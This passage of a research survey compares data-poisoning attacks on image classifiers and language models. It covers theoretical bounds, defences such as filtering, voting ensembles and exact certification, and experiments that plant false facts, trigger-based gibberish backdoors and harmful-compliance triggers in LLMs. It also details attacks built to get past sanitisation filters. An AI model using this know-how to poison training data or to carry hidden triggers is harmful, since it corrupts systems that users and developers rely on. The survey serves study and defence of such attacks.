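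Flexibility also matters for availability poisoning. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) studied attackers who try to maximise overall error and found that well-chosen regularisation partly protects against them. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that too little regularisation makes a model more brittle under attack, while too much lowers its accuracy when there is no attack. The best regularisation strength increased with the number of poisons. Attacks that slightly change every image also need a model flexible enough to fit the added patterns. Since flexibility can make a model more exposed to both kinds of poisoning, it cannot alone explain the difference between them.

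None of these studies varies the size of a network while attacking a single unmodified input. A direct test would be to train the same architecture at many widths, ranging from too small to fit the training set to far larger than necessary, and attack the same targets each time.

### The way a model learns

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, found that a single artificial neuron can hold a backdoor. Their model computes

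$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c,$$

a linear classifier with one squared term. The clean data form two bell-shaped clouds. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts those examples by a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and gives them the other class's label. The analysis assumes unlimited training data, so the model is the opposite of over-parameterised.

Without the squared term, the required trigger strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. Suppose the clean classifier is right 97.7% of the time and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. By the formula, an attacker who poisons 1% of one class needs a trigger about 23 times as large as the data's spread for a 90% success rate. An attacker who poisons 0.01% needs a trigger ten times as large as that.

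If training also aligns $u$ with the trigger, the squared term becomes a detector for it, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. With a hundredth of the poisons, the trigger then has to be about three times as strong, instead of ten times. In both cases, the loss of clean accuracy is much smaller than the share of poisons. Seddik and Seddik found the same difference between networks trained with fixed features and networks trained with adjustable features on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Learning new features therefore made the backdoor easier to plant, an effect that cannot be seen from the number of parameters.

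Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, shows that size can matter without over-parameterisation. He begins with a case where size makes no difference. An attacker who may place one example anywhere can control a linear regression with any number of parameters. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the parameters that the attacker wants, and let $g$ be the gradient needed to cancel the total gradient of the honest examples at $\alpha$. For a poison with $x = g$ and $y = \alpha \cdot g - 1$, the gradient is

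$$(\alpha \cdot x - y)\,x = g,$$

so training comes to rest at $\alpha$.

Hoang states the same result for logistic regression, but in that case Lu and colleagues' limit on each example's pull rules out some choices of $\alpha$. The attacker can then target a scaled-down copy of $\alpha$, which classifies every input the same way $\alpha$ does.

The number of parameters becomes important when the victim limits each example's influence, for instance by capping the length of its gradient. With $D$ parameters, $H$ honest examples and $P$ poisons, Hoang proves that the attacker can make training come to rest at any chosen parameters, with high probability, once

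$$D \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}.$$

In high dimensions, the gradients of random honest examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the direction in which the model should move. Each honest example therefore moves the model only slightly in that direction, whereas the attacker can choose poisons whose gradients all point the same way.

With one poison per 100 honest examples, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. The theorem also requires at least $6{,}272\,D \ln D$ honest examples, which is about 150 billion for a model of that size. Such a model is very large but has far fewer parameters than training examples. The attacker may choose parameters that give wrong outputs for every input or for only one, so the result applies to both kinds of poisoning.

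### What an attacker gains by knowing the target

Learning theory provides the best argument for linking flexibility to targeted poisoning in particular. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees the training set and the test input and can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples. The victim knows an attack is possible but doesn't know the target. If some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, the lowest error the victim can guarantee is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class.

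An equally powerful attacker who does not know the test input can do much less. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned against this attacker to an error proportional to $\eta$ alone. The lowest error the victim can guarantee is $2\eta$ if it must use one fixed classifier. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that this falls to $1.5\eta$ if the victim may randomise predictions, and to $\eta$ if the victim also knows how often each input occurs. With a larger VC dimension, the victim needs more training examples, but these limits do not rise.

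An example with coins shows why. Suppose there are 50 coins, each with a fixed side that it always lands on, and the victim has to learn that side for every coin. The training set has 200 tosses of each coin, 10,000 in total, and the attacker may replace 100 tosses, or 1%. Any combination of sides is possible across the 50 coins, so $d = 50$.

An attacker who knows which coin the test will use replaces half of that coin's 200 tosses with false ones. The victim sees 100 heads and 100 tails and can only guess. This works whichever coin the test uses, so the error rate is 50%, which equals $d\eta$.

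An attacker who does not know the target coin can create only one such tie. If the victim settles on the wrong answer for that coin, 2% of test cases ($2\eta$) go wrong. If the victim guesses at random each time, 1% do. Adding more coins would not help this attacker, because 100 replacements would still spoil only about 1% of the answers. An attacker who knows the target does better because all 100 replacements can be used on that coin.

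The distribution of the examples also matters. With ten equally common coins, each would have 1,000 tosses, and 100 false ones would not mislead a majority vote. The data would need nine rare coins with 200 tosses each and one common coin with 8,200 to approach the limit of $d\eta$ with $d = 10$. The attacker could then defeat the victim on any of the rare coins, which make up 18% of test cases, for an error of 9%. Targeted attackers do best on inputs with little evidence in the training set. A flexible model relies on such scarce evidence more often because it does not have to apply what it learned from other inputs.

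### When no classifier is perfect

The attacker's advantage grows when the correct answer is uncertain. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that the error in excess of the best classifier's is then of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If $d\eta$ is 0.01, this is 0.1, ten times as large. The victim can achieve this only by making random choices.

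A single fair coin shows why. The victim sees 10,000 tosses and predicts the next one by majority vote. Without an attack, the prediction is wrong half the time. Suppose an attacker knows how the next toss will land and can replace 100 of the earlier ones. The attacker can then reverse the majority whenever the number of heads is within about 100 of 5,000, which happens 95% of the time, so the victim's error rises to about 98%. An attacker who does not know how the next toss will land cannot raise the error, since any prediction is wrong half the time.

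The victim can recover most of the loss by taking the vote over about 100 random tosses. On average, only one of them is false, and one toss changes the result only when the vote is almost tied, so the error falls to about 58%. Chornomaz and colleagues use this strategy to introduce their general method, which chooses among classifiers at random, favouring those with fewer training errors.

### Why the bounds do not carry over to deep networks

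A network that can fit every labelling of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has a VC dimension $d$ of at least 50,000. If the attacker replaces one image, $\eta$ is 1/50,000 and $d\eta$ is at least 1, so the formula gives no useful guarantee against even a single poison. In experiments on fully trained networks, however, single poisons succeeded only occasionally, and for some images even hundreds failed.

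Part of the gap arises because the theory assumes an attacker with unlimited computation and free choice of images and labels, while most of the attacks on deep networks keep correct labels and make only small changes to the images. The bounds also describe the least favourable data, where each input must be learned separately. With photographs, learning to recognise one frog helps with others. A trained network may therefore behave as if it had a much smaller $d$ than its VC dimension, but nobody can calculate that value from the number of parameters.

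The guarantees also apply to the best possible learner, which need not resemble a network trained in the usual way. They support the qualitative claim that knowing the target helps more when predictions depend on separate pieces of evidence, but they can't be used to predict how many poisoned examples a ResNet-18 can withstand.

### Comparing the budgets

The budget thresholds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The threshold for losing about a fifth of overall accuracy is at least 60 times as high as the thresholds for misclassifying one chosen input.

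This gap is weak evidence about over-parameterisation because the thresholds come from separate studies, and neither study varied network size to see whether the gap changed.

A similar gap appears in the classifier with two weights. Suppose each feature of a poison must lie between $-1$ and 1. The attacker needs poisons equal to more than 76% of the clean set to reverse the weight of the ears, and with it most predictions, because the ears match the label in 88% of clean images and contradict it in 12%. Below that share, accuracy on clean images stays at 88%. Any share of poisons is enough to flip the prediction for the one frog if training lasts long enough, because no clean image counteracts the change in the texture's weight.

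In this small model, some changes require more poisoning than others only because the clean data constrain them more strongly. Over-parameterisation probably helps a targeted attacker in the same way, by adding directions in which the clean data constrain the model only weakly.

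## Detection and defence: why a held-out accuracy check finds one kind and misses the other

The most common safeguard, measuring accuracy on examples kept out of training, works well against availability poisoning but hardly at all against targeted poisoning. Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour where the clean training data barely constrain it, and held-out data of the same kind rarely test the model there.

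### The arithmetic of an accuracy check

Misclassifying one more CIFAR-10 test image lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than the random variation between training runs. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) compared 500 runs that differed only in their random seed, and accuracies near 90.5% were about as common as accuracies near 91.0%. An attacker would have to make the model misclassify 50 more test images to lower accuracy by that half point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of runs whose accuracies differed by more than one percentage point.

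Usually even the 0.01 points do not show up, because the target is not in the victim's test set. It may be a photograph that only the attacker has, or an email that nobody has sent yet. The victim could inspect every test prediction and find nothing wrong.

A strong availability attack is easy to notice by comparison. Gradient Canceling, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean set, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points.

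### When a whole class fails

An attack on one class falls between these extremes. It can lower accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, if predictions for the other classes stay the same. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested such an attack on a small network that sorts street recordings from Melbourne into six types of vehicle. Of about 9,600 clips, 84.4% were cars and 2.7% were trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, which is 0.5% of all clips but about 26% of the trucks in the training set. Over three training runs, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

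The experiment is less convincing than the bound. The percentages fit a test set with only 39 trucks. Misclassifying 37 of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, unless the network got better at other vehicles, and Dahme does not explain why accuracy didn't fall. Flipping 96 labels instead of 48 did not raise the success rate. Both results would make sense if the clean network already mistook many trucks for cars, but Dahme puts that rate at about 0%. Overall accuracy was also a poor measure for this task, since a program that always answered "car" would score about 84%.

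Measuring accuracy per class would expose this attack at once, but not a targeted attack. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so one more error lowers that class's accuracy by only 0.1 points. For groups smaller than a class, the victim would have to guess which group to check.

Dahme also recommends signing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset and verifying it before training. This detects any later change to the files or labels, whatever the attacker's goal. It doesn't detect poisons that were already in the data when the victim took the fingerprint, such as images that an attacker put online for others to collect.

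### When the check misses availability poisoning

Cinà and colleagues describe the usual practice of collecting data first and then splitting it into training and test sets. If the collected data contain poisons, so will both parts. Let $p$ be the share of poisons in the test set, $b$ the share of them for which the model gives the attacker's label, and $a$ the clean accuracy. The victim then measures

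$$(1-p)\,a + p\,b.$$

Suppose poisoning has lowered accuracy on clean inputs to 80%, poisoned examples make up 3% of the test set, and the model reproduces all their labels. The victim measures 80.6% accuracy, which understates the damage by only 0.6 points.

If the attacker has altered every image, $p$ is 1 and the measured accuracy no longer depends on clean accuracy. A victim who tested Fowl and colleagues' network on held-out images with the same kind of noise as its training images would probably measure high accuracy, even though the network did worse than guessing on clean images. The test data therefore have to come from a source the attacker could not reach.

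The victim also needs a baseline accuracy for comparison. Someone who has never trained a model on clean data for the same task can't easily tell whether 80% accuracy reflects poisoning or a difficult task. Drops smaller than the variation between training runs will also go unnoticed, but an availability attack that weak does little harm.

### Removing outliers and limiting the average loss

A low accuracy score does not show which training examples are poisoned. One common response is *data sanitisation*, which means deleting unusual examples before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much damage an attacker can still do after such a filter.

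Their filter deletes examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, either in any direction or along the line between the two class centres. Let $F$ be the region it accepts, $n$ the number of clean examples and $\varepsilon$ the number of poisons as a share of the clean set. For any fixed classifier $\theta$, no attack that passes the filter can push the total loss above

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\,\in\, F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

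Training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean examples and poisons together. The victim's model therefore cannot have a total loss above $U(\theta)$, whatever the poisons are, and its loss on the clean examples is part of that total. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so $U(\theta)$ is also an upper bound on the error rate. If some classifier has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in $F$, poisons equal to 3% of the clean set cannot raise the error rate above $0.05 + 0.03 \times 2 = 11\%$.

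This limit applies to the clean training examples. It carries over to new inputs only if the model does about equally well on both and deleting the clean outliers makes little difference. The argument also requires a loss with a single minimum that training reliably reaches, which a linear SVM has and a deep network does not.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested attacks against a filter that knew the true class centres. On MNIST's digits 1 and 7 and on Dogfish, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean set. The proven upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB film reviews, however, poisons equal to only 3% of the clean set raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to do harm while staying close to a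 class centre.

A real victim has to compute the centres from the poisoned data. Then, a 30% budget raised the error on the two digits to 40%, because the poisons shifted the centres and therefore the region the filter accepted. At budgets of up to 5%, the filter still protected both image datasets.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, then designed attacks to get past five kinds of filter. One filter deletes points that are far from their five nearest neighbours, but six nearly identical poisons can pass it because each has the other five as neighbours. With poisons equal to 3% of the clean set, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Older attacks, which ignored filters, failed against the same five. Stronger regularisation sometimes made things worse because the model could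 no longer fit the poisons as exceptions without harming its other predictions.

None of these limits protects a chosen input. A guarantee of at most 7% error allows 700 mistakes among 10,000 inputs, and the target can be one of them.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

A filter can look for feature collisions because the poison has one class's label but lies among another class's images in feature space. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Peri, Gupta and colleagues find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training example in feature space and delete the example if its label is not the most common one among them.

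If five poisoned ships lie among frogs and $k$ is 11, each poison has at most four other poisons among its neighbours. At least seven of the neighbours are frogs, so the filter deletes the poison. In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons. The victim doesn't know that number, but Peri and colleagues found that setting $k$ to one to two times the size of a class works well.

The filter removed 799 of 800 collision poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack in these tests succeeded without a defence and failed with the filter. Deleting the images farthest from their class centre removed only 395 of the 800 collision poisons.

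If the target belongs to a rare class, that class may have too few images to outnumber the poisons. In the experiments, copying the class's images until all classes were the same size solved this problem.

Peri and colleagues warn that the filter depends on poisons lying among another class's images, which gradient-matching poisons don't have to do. When Han and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 in 2026, it found an average of only 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, depending on the cap on pixel changes. It also found fewer than half of the poisons from newer versions of two collision attacks.

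### SAGE: learning from two confirmed poisons

Han and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, starts from a few examples that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10 there are 22 of them, two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22 in the feature space of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. If $s_j$ is the image's similarity to checked example $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, its score is

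$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With $\tau = 13$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all the clean examples scores 0.83, so SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, it would score 0.27 and stay.

SAGE found, on average, at least 480 of 500 poisons when tested against feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It deleted 1.5–2.0% of the training set, and a third to a half of the deleted images were clean. At most one attack in 20 still succeeded. Training the feature extractor took 30 minutes, and filtering 50,000 images took four minutes.

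Accuracy was 0.3 to 5.1 points lower with a defence than without one, but the largest losses may not come from the filtering. In the gradient-matching tests, Deep k-NN deleted about 205 of 50,000 images, 19 of them poisons, yet accuracy fell by five points and attack success fell from 75% to 10%. So few deletions can hardly explain either change, and the victim models with and without a defence may have been trained differently. The counts of poisons found are therefore better evidence of how well a defence works than the success rates are.

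On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, and Bullseye Polytope's successes fell from six to two in 20 trials. Han and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and make their poisons less alike, or what happens if the checked clean images include a poison.

The two confirmed poisons may be hard to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this type. If 1% of the images are poisons and an inspector recognises 14% of those, the inspector would have to check about 1,400 randomly chosen images, on average, to find two. An investigation after a known incident might find them sooner.

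SAGE's tests covered targeted and backdoor attacks but not availability poisoning. No filter of this kind can help against an attacker who has altered every image, because there are no clean images to keep.

### Voting, and a guarantee for each prediction

These filters come with no proof that a particular prediction is safe. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one by changing how the victim trains. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ separate groups, based only on the example itself. The victim trains one network on each group, and the networks vote on every new input. Adding or deleting one training example changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

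Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph of a frog, with 32 votes for "frog", 13 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. In the worst case, each poisoned example added to the training set turns a "frog" vote into a "dog" vote. After nine, "frog" still leads 23 to 22, but a tenth could change the answer. The prediction therefore survives any nine added examples, however the attacker designs them. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion plus an addition and can affect two groups, so the same vote guarantees the prediction against only four altered images.

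The fourth column of the table shows the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and provably safe. The times are for training all the networks on one graphics processor.

| Dataset and permitted changes | Networks | Clean accuracy (%) | Changes survived | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 50 | 70.16 | 9 | 1.2 |
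| CIFAR-10, additions and deletions | 250 | 55.65 | 5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 50 | 90.89 | 25 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 | 6.6 |

With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 network sees only about 1,000 images, which is why accuracy is so low. More groups allow a larger lead but make each network worse. If the attacker can only flip labels, the victim can safely learn the features from all the images without using any labels, and accuracy stays near 90%. (The times for label flips leave out this step.)

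This guarantee covers both kinds of poisoning. Levine and Feizi let the attacker choose a new set of poisons for every test image, while an availability attacker has to use one set for all of them, which is harder. So any attack that adds nine images to CIFAR-10 leaves accuracy at 50% or more and cannot flip any prediction that has a certificate for nine. Steinhardt and colleagues' limit does not protect individual predictions, because a model can do well on average and still get some inputs wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the model without poisoned training data.

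On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers only nine added images, or 0.018% of the clean set, whereas gradient matching typically alters 500. The defence also lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. That loss makes little sense against availability poisoning, and is worthwhile against targeted poisoning only if a single error would do serious harm. On MNIST, the same method protects against hundreds of added images and lowers accuracy by a few points.

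*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that defences may have limited room for improvement. If its conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Even then, voting may not protect enough predictions when data is sparse. When an attacker could poison both the labels and the links of a network graph, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) could use only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions were provably safe against a single poison.

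Part of the weakness comes from assuming that one poisoned example always changes a vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flipped labels each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 7 to 3 for "frog", and ties go to "dog". The older method assumes that two flipped labels could change two votes and produce a tie, so it guarantees the prediction against only one flipped label. If each "frog" network needs at least 40 flipped labels to change its vote, the prediction is guaranteed against 79.

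On CIFAR-10, the median number of label flips certified was up to 26.5% higher for this method with ten networks than for the older method with 1,000. The method covers only label flips, and its calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use looser limits for ordinary networks.

### Computing the worst attack exactly

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, leave the training procedure unchanged and search for the worst possible attack on it. They write the attacker's options, every training step and the final test as one system of equations and inequalities, in which some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker alters example 17. A general-purpose solver then searches for harmful attacks while proving limits on the harm any attack could do.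 When the worst attack found matches the proven limit, the answer is exact.

The method can handle either kind of poisoning, because only the attacker's objective differs between them. Sosnin and colleagues formulate a version for attacks on chosen inputs, but their experiments test only damage to overall performance. In one experiment, an attacker who could change 50 of 320 labels by a limited amount kept a regression model's training loss oscillating instead of settling.

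All the models in these experiments were linear and trained on 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For more flipped labels, the solver still gave a valid limit on the damage, but not an exact one. Older, faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in the same tests.

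Each result also holds for only one random initialisation and one order of the training examples, so a victim who retrains with a different seed needs a new proof.

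## Whether the distinction holds for language models

During *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, most of it from the web. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the model with a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. An attacker can poison either stage, and can still aim to lower overall performance or to cause errors on chosen inputs. But many attacks on language models fall between these two kinds, because no single accuracy figure describes how good the model is and one false statement can affect the answers to many questions.

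### What replaces accuracy and the target

An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A language model can name the capital of France in one word, mention it in an essay or use it in a travel plan, so researchers measure general ability with collections of tests. One common test, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and others cover common-sense reasoning or truthfulness. Poisoning can lower some of these scores without changing the others.

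For a language model, general degradation means worse results on prompts unrelated to the poisons, while a targeted error is a wrong answer about a subject the attacker chose. But some prompts depend on the altered fact without asking for it. For example, poisons that change a model's answer about which city is a country's capital could also change its answer about which currency to take there. The currency error could be a side effect or what the attacker wanted.

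The target can also be a whole task rather than a single input, as in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning. With a poisoning budget of 1%, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models, each in the set-up that affected it most. Less than 0.5% of the effect spilled over to other tasks, and standard benchmark scores fell by at most one percentage point. This resembles a subpopulation attack, because the attack affects every prompt that fits a description the attacker chooses.

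### False capitals and a guessing game

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how far a false fact spreads into decisions that depend on it. They continued training eight models on short statements about countries and their capitals. For each chosen country, the poisoned training data included 1,000 extra statements naming a false capital, such as Berlin for France. A control model received the same number of extra statements naming the true capital.

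The control matters because further training on narrow material can damage a model even when every statement in the material is true. In a separate test, a Llama model trained on true statements still answered direct questions about capitals correctly, but on 768 prompts that required a choice between A and B, it just repeated a passage from its training text.

After training on the false data, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons.

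The results are different in a game that uses a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is among four of the cities, and then picks the city that best fits the answers. The program is fixed, so its pick can change only if the model's answers change. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs.

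| Model | False capital picked, control | False capital picked, poisoned | Correct, control | Correct, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
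| Kimi-Linear-48B | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

Every model's accuracy fell, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points, but the models chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 points more often. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 points. It chose the false capital 10.3 points more often, and the other 16.1 points went to cities that the poisons had not linked to the country.

Conflicting information about a single fact can cause those other errors, even though they look like general damage. Paris and Berlin have different answers to four of the seven questions and the same answers to the other three. If a model answers two of the four as if the capital were Paris and two as if it were Berlin, its answers fit Paris, Berlin and one other city equally well. One more mistake can then make the program pick that other city, even though the conflicting information was only about Paris and Berlin.

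The questions that put both capitals on the same side help distinguish the two explanations, because their correct answer is the same whichever capital the model has learned. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on these questions rose from 73.1% to 76.2%, while accuracy on the questions that separate the capitals fell from 68.7% to 54.7%. Accuracy fell only where the altered fact changes the answer, as one would expect from targeted poisoning. The 1.5B model showed the same pattern.

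In a separate run with 128 false statements per country, Gemma's accuracy fell on both the separating questions (from 86.8% to 73.7%) and the same-side ones (from 89.3% to 70.2%). The model seems to have become worse at this type of question in general, although the evidence comes from one run. Every board concerned a country whose capital the poisons had changed, so we can't tell from the game whether answers about other countries got worse.

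"Targeted poisoning with side effects" fairly describes the results for the small Qwen models, if the target is taken to be everything that depends on the fact. Gemma's result is closer to availability poisoning. The share of poisoned data was also far larger than in most targeted attacks on images. In the 0.5B and 1.5B runs, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens.

### What direct questions miss

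A defender who asked the model for each capital could miss some of the poisoning. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, Qwen2.5-0.5B still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. In these cases, the false statements had nearly closed the gap between the two capitals' probabilities without reversing their order.

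Correction can fail in a similar way. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones and later retrained the model on the true ones. It then favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its game accuracy was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A clean model given the same extra training reached 88.4%. Before correction, the poisoned models had been right on 81–94% of boards, so the collapse came from combining poisoning with correction. When the false statements had only been added alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

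### Whether standard benchmarks notice

A broad benchmark can miss targeted poisoning in a language model, just as a held-out accuracy check can miss it in an image classifier. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on texts that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model then favoured the false version on all 12 test questions about the spleen's position. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, so getting all of them wrong would lower the score by 0.04 points. The model still correctly answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location.

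MMLU accuracy fell from 77.35% to 69.35%, but nearly all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the falsehood. A control model trained on correct texts about the spleen fell to 69.56%. A similar pair of models, one trained on the true capital of Spain and the other on a false one, differed by 0.31 points, which is within the margin of error.

These comparisons are not very stable. When the prompt included five solved examples, the model trained on the false capital scored 1.16 points below its control, too large a difference to attribute to the choice of questions. In one repetition with a new random seed, the control did so badly that the poisoned model scored 10 points higher. A small general effect is therefore possible.

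Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, found that training on false statements about specific facts also caused some wider damage. They continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 well-known facts. As the share of false statements rose, the models gave fewer correct answers and more often gave the specific false alternative, while the share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%. Common-sense reasoning got worse, but scores on alignment tests hardly changed. The training text contained only these statements, so exposure was much more concentrated than it would normally be in web data.

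### When the target is a story

During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts falsely stated that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people, and had charged 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, or 1.76% of the training tokens. They asked it 12 questions about the fires, 10 of which did not mention arson, and repeated the experiment with three training runs.

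The model asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 13 or 133.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages mentioned arson arrests but gave the correct number, 24, 58.3% of answers falsely claimed arrests. When the passages mentioned charges but gave the number as 183, no answers falsely claimed arrests, although 41.7% repeated the number. The attack success rate for such a topic therefore depends on whether the researcher counts false numbers or false claims of arrests.

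### Gibberish after a trigger

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied an attack that is harder to classify. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to random text. With 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100.

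The team used *perplexity* to measure how garbled the text was. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

By the definitions used for images, this attack is a backdoor, because the model keeps its general abilities. It does cause a loss of function, and the researchers' name for it, "denial-of-service attack", suggests availability poisoning.

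The classification depends on how common the trigger is. A phrase that only the attacker types doesn't affect other users, but if the trigger is the name of a company or a disease, ordinary users will set off the effect themselves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists, as one way to degrade a model, making it answer certain phrases with nonsense so that users get no useful response on those topics. That would be an availability attack on part of the model's use. The figure of 250 documents may not apply to such an attack, because a common name also appears in many clean documents, which would counteract the poisoned ones.

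### Number of documents or share of the data

In the 250-document study, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

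A likely reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change what the model has learned about it. The team also suggests that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents.

False facts are different, because ordinary text contradicts them. In the capitals experiment, the training data for the two smallest Qwen models kept 465 true statements about each altered country. With 500 false statements, the false capital beat the true one in 54.5% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000 it did so in all of them. Churina and colleagues found that models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and over 55% when at least 90% were. (Their summary gives the "over 55%" figure for the whole range from 50% upwards.) Both experiments changed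 the number of false statements along with their share, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

Churina and colleagues found that answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. This suggests that competition from true statements isn't the only factor, since that alone should make obscure facts the easiest to overwrite.

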